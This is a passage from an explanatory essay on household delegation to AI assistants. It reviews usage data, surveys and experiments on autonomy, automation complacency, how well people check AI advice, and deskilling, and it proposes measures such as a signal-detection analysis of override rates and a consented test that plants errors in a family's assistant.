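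For this reason the reports also rate how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). In Anthropic's June 2026 edition, Claude Code conversations scored on average 0.37 points higher than those in ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people were producing, since an app leaves more decisions open than a translation. The rest came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The clearest case is blog posts, which took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation and a single prompt in the median Claude Code session.

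Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that ran on the same class of model, so a better model does not fully explain the difference. People who want to delegate may prefer Claude Code. But if the product itself has an effect, a family that moved from a chat window to an agent could hand over more of each decision without choosing to.

The two measures can also conflict. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic found slightly more augmentation on Claude.ai, which seems to suggest that people kept more control, but it also found that users gave Claude more autonomy.

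### When the users change

All these figures describe whoever was using Claude that week. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as new sign-ups brought in more casual users. Programmers were also moving their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts separately.

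Such changes can shift a share even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose that 30% of long-standing users' conversations are directive and 40% of newcomers' are. If newcomers grow from a fifth of conversations to half, the overall share rises from 32% to 35%. The overall share can rise even if both groups delegate less. If each group's share fell by two points over the same period, to 28% and 38%, the overall share would still rise from 32% to 33%.

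Many of the new personal conversations in February were simple questions about sport or the weather. Such questions presumably count as "learning", a form of augmentation, so an increase in them could make the public look more collaborative. Appel and colleagues found the 2025 rise in directive use across many kinds of task, so a change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain it, but they acknowledged that the users themselves might have changed.

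A panel, which follows the same households over time, would remove this problem because newcomers could not change the rate. It would have to keep track of households that stop using the assistant, because those that continue are likely to be the ones it suits.

### Experience seems to point both ways

In Anthropic's February data from Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than other users to hand over a task by directive and more likely to work on it in several rounds. Anthropic had expected people to delegate more as they got used to an assistant. The long-standing users' conversations also succeeded more often, by Claude's own assessment.

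On Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users handed over more decisions than new users did. By default the program used to ask for permission before each action, but users could switch the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

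The stages of a decision partly reconcile the two results. Users who turn on automatic approval hand over only the carrying out of a decision, whereas users who give a directive hand over the whole task at once. Someone could spend ten rounds working out what they want and then let the software do it without asking again. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that in coding sessions each prompt set off more work by Claude when users showed more expertise in the task, about 12 actions for experts against five for novices. Knowing what to ask for seems to make it easier to let the software do the rest.

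This is an interpretation, since neither study followed the same people across both products. The studies also don't show that experience causes the difference. Early adopters may always have worked differently, and people who found Claude disappointing after a month are missing from the experienced group. Some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people eventually changing a setting that annoyed them.

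Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it more. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The technology site The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, because the rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran uninterrupted.

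The Decoder's caution seems warranted, because the two groups had different reasons to interrupt. A new user who approves each action can stop Claude by refusing permission, but someone who has switched off the requests can only interrupt. Part of the increase may therefore replace refusals rather than add to supervision. Not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something, but in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate also does not measure how well people spot mistakes.

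The approval figures have since become harder to interpret because the default changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 an automated check began to replace users' approval by default on individual and team plans, with most other Claude apps due to follow in late October. A company that changed a setting could likewise sharply raise household delegation rates overnight in thousands of homes. A researcher would therefore need to record the defaults along with the decisions.

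Household life differs from coding, and Anthropic itself warns that its findings from Claude Code may not carry over to other fields. A programmer can run tests to check the work and can usually restore an earlier version if it is wrong. The parents cannot unsend a message to the grandmother, and they may learn less from experience than a programmer does, because a bad insurance policy can look good for years.

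### Shopping, money and scheduling

The usage logs offer some evidence about home life. In November 2025, Anthropic looked separately at conversations about personal life management and everyday tasks. These conversations scored about 3.5 out of 5 for autonomy, much the same as those about software development. Claude estimated that users could have done the tasks themselves 96% of the time, compared with 82% for software. If that is right, people were handing over everyday tasks for convenience rather than because they were stuck. However, Claude could not test users' abilities, so its estimates were guesses.

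When shopping, people appear to have used chat mostly for the earlier stages, gathering information and weighing options. Conversations comparing products were among the personal uses that grew in early 2026. In the June edition, Anthropic found that a quarter of personal conversations produced an explanation and another 22% a recommendation, both of which belong to these earlier stages. The logs don't record what people then bought or whether they considered anything else.

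Anthropic rated the autonomy of individual agent actions from 1 to 10 in traffic from other companies' software that runs on Claude. Restaurant reservations scored 3 to 4, near the bottom of the observed range, which means the agent was mostly following explicit instructions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 and trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7, although Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades were real. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, while finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. The data are from around the beginning of 2026, and household agents have had most of a year to spread since then.

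These figures cannot show a household's delegation rate because they leave out the decisions people made without Claude. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies of people consulting AI about health, law and financial planning, but observe that most of them examine intentions, willingness or self-reported use rather than what people actually relied on. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient to say how widespread delegation in their strong sense has become.

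### What people want to hand over

The evidence is better on what people would like to delegate. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 scenarios, such as adjusting the heating, booking travel or coping with emotional distress, with five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area, giving 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

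Only 15% of the answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". The rest fell in between, with "a moderate amount" and "a lot" each at about 26%. On a scale from 0 to 4, travel had the highest average (2.40), just ahead of communication (2.37). Household management averaged 2.09 and personal finance 2.07, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average (1.51).

The average for finance hides a split. Finance had the third-highest share of people who wanted to hand over everything (17%) and the second-highest share who wanted to hand over nothing (19%). Two parents in the same home could easily fall into opposite groups, and a single rate for the household would then suit neither parent.

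Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. One extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with almost half a point more desired automation, after adjusting for the other factors. People also wanted to delegate more when they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less when they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no detectable difference once the model included the other factors, which is surprising given how high these concerns were for finance and mental health.

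Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe how they would want the AI to do the task, and concluded that many favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an assistant to find a time for an appointment but to ask before confirming it. About a quarter of the usable answers asked the AI both to help or collaborate and to act by itself, but only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted or not thought about it. The answers do not show which, and the difference would strongly affect how people reacted to an assistant that stopped asking.

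The scenarios were hypothetical, so respondents risked nothing by saying they would let an AI agent manage their money. All of them had used AI before, 62% viewed it positively and more than half used a chatbot at least daily, so the results probably overstate the general public's willingness to delegate to AI. The scenarios averaged fewer than 60 answers each, which is too few to compare individual tasks reliably, so the high score for communication does not show that people would let an agent handle a message to their grandmother.

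Chiatti and colleagues distinguish intended delegation, which is what people say they would hand over, from enacted delegation, which is what they are observed to hand over. Their experiment measured intended delegation. Fifty-six students and others at a technical university in Milan each answered seven questions about short videos and inspected what they took to be an AI system's answers. After each question, they said how they would use the system for a similar task. In 59% of the 392 cases they said they would use it but verify the result, in 29% they would reject its help, and in the remaining 12% they would delegate fully. Chiatti and colleagues also propose, but have not yet tested, a way to study enacted delegation by recording how much control people transfer, what they do to oversee the work afterwards and whether they take control back.

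The gap between what a household wants to delegate and what it does delegate may be more informative than either one. Suppose the parents say in January that they want to write to the grandmother themselves, and by June the assistant is writing to her every week. This is one decision out of a hundred, so it would barely change the delegation rate. But unless the parents have changed their minds, it is a fairly direct sign that the family is no longer acting on its own aims.

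The parents' preferences may well have changed, because people seem to come to prefer what they already do. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, even after adjustment for trust. In the Milan experiment, the odds of choosing a more delegating option rose by about 22% with each successive task, again after adjustment for trust, though the study was not designed to show whether people were learning, tiring or getting used to the system. A researcher who first asked the parents in June might find no gap between what they delegate and what they want to delegate. Researchers need to ask before the household starts using the assistant, and if the answer later changes, they should ask why.

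## Whether people still check what the AI tells them

A family can hand over most of its decisions and still control them, as long as someone notices when the assistant gets one wrong. In most responses in the Milan experiment, participants said they intended to check. Research on what people do is less encouraging. It began decades before chatbots, with studies of pilots and industrial plant operators.

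That research describes two related problems. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually been right, as when a parent stops reading the weekly meal plan in March because the plans in January and February were fine. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, as when a parent reads the insurance recommendation carefully but never looks at another insurer.

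### Why a reliable system weakens checking

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with a job they do badly, which is watching for faults. Experiments on vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and tapping "approve" takes even less attention.

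Bainbridge also noted that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then expects the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Closer attention would not solve this problem, because the operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. Parents whose assistant has compared forty insurers are in a similar position. They cannot repeat the comparison, so they can only judge whether the top-ranked insurer seems reasonable.

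In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. The technical report *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design. Twenty-four adults worked at a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer watched four gauges and corrected malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, and the computer missed some. When it did, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. A green "OK" light stayed on even when the computer had missed a malfunction.

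For one group, the computer was equally reliable in every block, catching 87.5% of malfunctions for half of these people and 56.25% for the other half. For the second group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The second group soon became good at catching what the computer missed, with a detection rate above 80% after the fourth block, while the first group's rate stayed low. When the computer stopped catching any malfunctions in the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but did not catch up.

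Constant reliability seems to have dulled attention more than high reliability did, though people often cite the experiment as proof that the more reliable a system is, the less anyone checks it. Among people whose computer's reliability never varied, those with the 56% version did no better than those with the 87.5% version. This surprised Parasuraman and colleagues, but with so few people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures efficiently whatever the computer's reliability.

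In their 2010 review of the later research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system has not flagged and to follow wrong advice, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. They argued that the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

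### What carries over from cockpits to homes

Divided attention carries over most directly to households. The parent who approves an insurance policy on the train is also reading messages and listening for the station. The misleading green light also has an equivalent, because an assistant usually words a wrong recommendation as fluently as a right one.

But the people in the simulator could see the true reading on the gauge in front of them, while a parent would have to find the policy document and read it. The simulator also gave immediate feedback, because the pointer jumped back to the centre after a correct key press. A family gets no feedback on its insurance until it makes a claim. And airlines train and pay pilots to monitor their instruments, while a family probably got an assistant so that it could stop thinking about insurance.

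The parents could check what the AI tells them far more thoroughly than a pilot could, if they wanted to, because they don't have to catch a bad policy within ten seconds. They can often cancel it the following week.

Designers can try to make people check, though this may not help those who need it most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Harvard research on "forcing functions", features that push users to think before they accept a suggestion. The people who benefited most already tended to reason things through.

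### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

The most widely discussed recent evidence is Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. Its three preregistered experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

Each participant tried seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants had a chat window beside the puzzle, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short, confident explanation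 each time. Because Shaw and Nave planted the errors, their results show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often chatbots produce them.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right, about 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points fewer (the abstract gives 15). They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

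The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle, which made them less accurate overall but did not clearly change how well they told good advice from bad. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. Money and feedback therefore made people better at telling good advice from bad, but they still followed most of the wrong answers.

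People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some people may have reported trusting the chatbot because they had just relied on it.

### How strong the evidence is

"Surrender" is a strong word for what these experiments measured. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and more than half of the answers were wrong even without AI. Some participants who appear to have followed the chatbot would have given the same answer anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the 80% follow rate, because it compares participants who had access to the chatbot with a group that did not. The 14-point figure understates the effect on people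 who used the chatbot, since it includes puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

Participants also had little reason to expect sabotage, because anyone who had used ChatGPT could reasonably expect it to solve a short arithmetic puzzle. Since each person took part in a single session, the experiments cannot show whether checking declines over months of use. Shaw and Nave acknowledge this limitation, along with the laboratory setting and the reliance on one type of puzzle.

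Two later papers found related effects with different tasks, though neither is a direct replication. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, observe that following AI advice is usually rational, so it is hard to tell whether people are losing judgement or efficiently leaving work to the AI. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they therefore used questions that the AI system almost always got wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

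In the first of these experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later one, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The questions had been chosen to defeat the AI system, which rules out that people followed its advice because it was good. But people could not know how the questions had been chosen, so the results do not quite show that they were unreasonable to follow it.

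In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of science and reasoning questions with a chatbot that was consistently right, consistently wrong or a mixture of the two. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the reliable chatbot's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable one's 21% of the time. When they did not, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so they had apparently not learned which to trust. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test answered only 47% correctly when choosing between two options, and people who know so little about a subject have almost nothing to check an answer against.

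These papers help answer whether money or feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants more careful, which their study left open. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the money. When wrong answers cost people ten cents and right ones earned them ten, those with access to AI asked for its advice slightly less often and got 5 to 7 percentage points more answers right. Jones and colleagues found that feedback made a much larger difference. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but feedback probably matters more than money. This is a problem for households, which have plenty at stake in their insurance but seldom find out whether they chose well.

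Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the chatbot from the start and became warier only when they saw it fail. Complacency is usually explained as trust that builds up as a system proves reliable. If people instead begin by trusting an assistant, researchers who look for a decline in checking will miss the households that never checked.

### Why the override rate misleads

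The simplest measure of checking is the override rate, the share of recommendations a household rejects or changes. An assistant's log could supply this without extra work, but the rate has the same weakness as a count of approvals.

Suppose the assistant makes 200 recommendations in each of two homes, and 20 in each home are wrong. Each household rejects 18 recommendations, so both have an override rate of 9%.

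| | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 180 | 3 | 14 |
| Override rate | 9% | 9% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 1.7% | 7.8% |

The catch rate is the share of the assistant's wrong outputs that the household notices and rejects. Home A catches three quarters of them and Home B catches a fifth. Most of the advice Home B rejects is good, perhaps because someone there dislikes getting cooking advice.

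The catch rate can mislead too if it stands alone. A household that rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100% without having checked anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it, deals with this by combining the two kinds of rejection:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the catch rate, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the household rejects. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 20% becomes −0.84. For Home A, *d′* is 0.67 − (−2.13), or about 2.8. For Home B, it is −0.84 − (−1.42), or about 0.6. A household that rejects good and bad advice at the same rate scores zero, whatever that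 rate is.

Applying the formula to the follow rates that Shaw and Nave report gives a rough idea of how well their participants checked:

| Participants who consulted the chatbot | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Third experiment, control group | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

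These scores are only approximate because they pool people who may have differed a lot. Still, participants in the first experiment did about as well as Home B, and even those with money and feedback did much worse than Home A.

The distinction matters for judging attempts to make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) discusses an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and made numerical estimates with AI advice. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Warnings changed people's awareness more readily than their behaviour, and making advice harder to use could reduce reliance on it without helping people tell good advice from bad. In a household, such a reduction would raise the override rate but leave *d′* unchanged.

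Warnings may still help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to absorb an AI system's biases. Making answers easier to check also looks promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* covers another experiment, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but citing sources was associated with less reliance on the wrong ones.

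### Testing a household with planted errors

A researcher would struggle to calculate a household's catch rate in ordinary life, because nobody records the errors that the family misses. One solution is to plant errors deliberately. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether the screeners notice.

The family would first agree that a researcher may alter a few of the assistant's recommendations at some point over the next few months. The alterations would have to be harmless, so a family with a nut allergy would never get a meal plan with nuts in it. The researcher could add a dish that everybody has said they hate to a meal plan, put four bottles of detergent in a grocery basket instead of one, or change the summary of an insurance policy to show an excess of £1,000 when the parents had asked for £250. The researcher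 would hold back any order or message based on an altered recommendation, and would tell the family afterwards.

For each planted error, the researcher would record whether anyone rejected it, corrected it or asked about it. Calculating a false alarm rate would also require someone to review a sample of unaltered recommendations, since some will contain the assistant's own mistakes. Running the test in January and again in June, with errors of similar difficulty, would show whether the family's checking had changed. Natural errors would make this comparison harder because they may become rarer or subtler as the assistant improves.

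A handful of planted errors is too few to measure one family's catch rate precisely. If a family caught three out of five, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%. Twenty errors would narrow the range, but planting that many in a few months might change the behavior the researcher is trying to measure. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Families who know about the test might also read their recommendations more carefully than usual, at least for the first few weeks. Planting a few errors in each of several hundred homes would probably be better, giving a good estimate for the group but only a rough one for each family.

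The test would also miss several things, even with enough errors:

- Errors of taste or feeling. A researcher cannot plant an error in a message to the grandmother without knowing what the right message would be.
- Slow steering. If the assistant began to favour insurers who paid for placement, each recommendation might look acceptable by itself.
- Actions that nobody sees. If the assistant reorders groceries overnight, there is no recommendation for the family to reject.
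- Errors that people notice and ignore. A parent may see the extra detergent and decide that it will get used eventually.

A short interview after each test would help with the detergent. The other omissions call for different measures.

### When checking less is rational

One could reasonably object that none of this is a loss of control. If an assistant makes fewer mistakes, a sensible family should check it less, just as most people have stopped checking the arithmetic on supermarket receipts. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational and may even be the best policy when the AI system is statistically better.

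Their own data support the objection more than the name suggests. In the first experiment, following the chatbot fairly uncritically worked better than having no chatbot. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people without it. Assuming people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have had to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the puzzles before access reduced their accuracy.

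A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. It is worthwhile if

*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *q* is the probability that a check would reveal the error, and *L* is the loss if the error goes through.

Suppose a parent needs an hour to check an insurance recommendation and values that hour at £15. A wrong policy carries a 1% chance of leaving the family with a £40,000 bill for flood damage, an expected loss of £400. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and the parent would spot 75% of its errors, a check saves 0.10 × 0.75 × £400 = £30 on average and is worth the hour. If the assistant improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, a check saves £6 on average and is not worth the hour. For groceries, where a mistake might cost £3, even a check that takes £1 worth of the parent's time would not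 be worthwhile at either error rate.

So people can check less and still be using good judgement. But the parent in this example knows how often the assistant is wrong, and a real parent has to find that out. Someone who stops checking altogether no longer learns the error rate, and would not notice if an update made the assistant worse. Checking one recommendation in ten, chosen at random, would keep the estimate current with a tenth of the work.

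The value of *q* is a bigger problem for the objection. Suppose the assistant is still wrong 10% of the time, but the parent has lost the ability to read a policy closely and would spot only 20% of its errors. A check now saves £8, which is less than it costs. Not checking is therefore rational both for a family with an excellent assistant and for a family that can no longer tell whether its assistant is any good, but only the first family could still check effectively if it chose to.

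An observer could try to tell these families apart by planting errors with different stakes. A household that misses the extra detergent but catches the £1,000 excess seems to be saving its attention for what matters. If it misses both, the observer could give the parents another altered policy summary with the full document and ask them to look for a mistake. If they find it, they were able to check earlier but chose not to. If they still can't find it, inattention no longer explains the problem.

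## What people can still do without the AI

Suppose the parents have a free evening and the full policy in front of them, and they still can't find the mistake. They may have lost the ability to read a policy. They may never have learned, because an assistant has always handled their insurance. Or they may be able to do it but have given up partway through. Any of these would lower their unaided performance, and a single test would not show which had happened.

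A few more observations would help. This is what one would expect to see in each case:

| | Earlier unaided score | Questions left blank | Effect of a reward for trying | Effect of a short refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill has decayed | High | Few | Small | Large |
| The person never learned it | Low | Varies | Small | Small |
| The person has stopped trying | High | Many | Large | Small |

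The last column relies on an old finding in memory research that people relearn something faster than they first learned it. Deskilling covers both abilities that have decayed and abilities that were never acquired. Someone who has stopped trying still has the ability, though they may soon lose it if they never use it.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which progressed from ones like 5/6 − 1/3 to problems with three steps. About half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning,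 and everyone worked on the same last three problems alone.

Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so skipping is a fairly direct sign that someone had decided not to bother. The second trial repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions. On the final three problems, the results were:

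| | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more people who were weak at math in the AI group. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

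The evidence that people did worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up. Skipping cannot explain the whole gap, because even among the problems that people attempted in the first trial, those who had used AI solved about 71% and the others about 83%. The gap probably comes from a mixture of less practice and less effort. The control group had just worked through 12 problems and seen the solution after every mistake, while many people in the AI group had practised very little. Decay is not a plausible explanation, because people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes.

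In the second trial, participants also reported how they had used the assistant:

| | Solved | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Asked for hints or clarification (27%) | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Did not use it (12%) | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not be what did the damage, and asking for hints may not be safe. Liu and colleagues warn that these differences are not necessarily causal, and the third row supports their warning. People who ignored the assistant did much better than the control group, who never had one. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to teach anyone fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and those who asked for answers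 probably less so. The groups did not differ detectably on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems and could easily have missed a difference.

Ten minutes of easy answers can make people worse at whatever they do next, but an experiment that short can't show how the effect adds up over years. If every session permanently lowered a student's score by six points, two weeks of daily homework would leave the student unable to solve anything, so most of the effect must wear off or level off. Whatever remains after a year could be negligible or serious. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They suggest that it could reinforce itself, because quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes the next unaided attempt feel harder. A longer trial could test this hypothesis.

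### Skills people never acquire

Unlike the parents, the fourteen-year-old may have no earlier ability to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) isolated this case in a trial for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

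The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the control group. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The widest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group learned to do this by making more errors and having to fix them.

Some participants learned a lot while using the assistant. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code scored lowest, at 24%, and were also slow. These groups were tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so Anthropic does not claim that the way they used it caused the difference. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it did not measure how much they retained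 later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, since composing a question at least required people to think about the problem.

A longer experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed more than 200 chess club members for 12 weeks. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a page about the software they built, describes the design. All the students played against a chess engine set to their level. At critical moments, the software told them that a strong move was available but didn't show it. After the student moved, it explained what the best move had been. The researchers randomly gave some students a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

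Students without the button improved by 64% and students with it by 30%. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the difference remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks after training ended. The study is therefore better evidence about lasting skill than the trials that tested people within minutes.

Students used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they were pressing it every three or four moves, even though they told the interviewers they knew this was bad for their chess. The researchers emphasise this awareness in their own account of the results in INSEAD Knowledge. Strong players over-used the button too. A family that resolves to use its assistant only when necessary might also find its use increasing.

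Both groups improved, however, so the button slowed learning but did not destroy any skill. The study had no group without AI, so it compares two kinds of help. Students with the button also completed fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from playing less. The researchers explain the result using the "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a learner can manage with support. In an objection that affects this explanation more than the results, Glessmer (2026) argues that the original idea depended on social interaction with a teacher or more capable peers, and that the researchers should have given their version another name.

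### Help that leaves the work to the person

The chess students who improved most also had AI help, which prompted them to look harder. Hamsa Bastani and other colleagues had earlier tested a similar contrast with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, the students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took alone. Another group used a version that guided them, and PsyPost reports that their exam scores matched those of students who had no AI.

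Guidance therefore prevented the harm in this trial but produced no extra learning. The students also misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with the guided version thought they had done significantly better.

In another trial in the same review, AI guidance did raise skill. The 968 participants practised writing or speaking with empathy while an AI system assessed their attempts and coached them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect, on most of the qualities measured. This is probably the most relevant result for a parent who has to write to the grandmother, since the parent could write the message and ask the assistant what might hurt.

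*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that researchers in all these trials randomised the tool people used and could at best partly observe who did the thinking. Guidance plausibly works by making people think for themselves, but the trials do not directly establish this.

What people ask AI about matters too. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, analysed 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players did better after seeking AI feedback on their failures and worse after seeking it on their successes, but they were far more likely to seek it after a success.

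A guiding tool only helps if people put up with it. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints in a session. A fourteen-year-old's homework app could reasonably do this, but the parents would probably switch to an assistant that just found them a policy. None of these trials tested the question that matters most for the parents, which is whether guidance helps adults keep a household skill they already have.

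### Skills people had and may have lost

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

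Before AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

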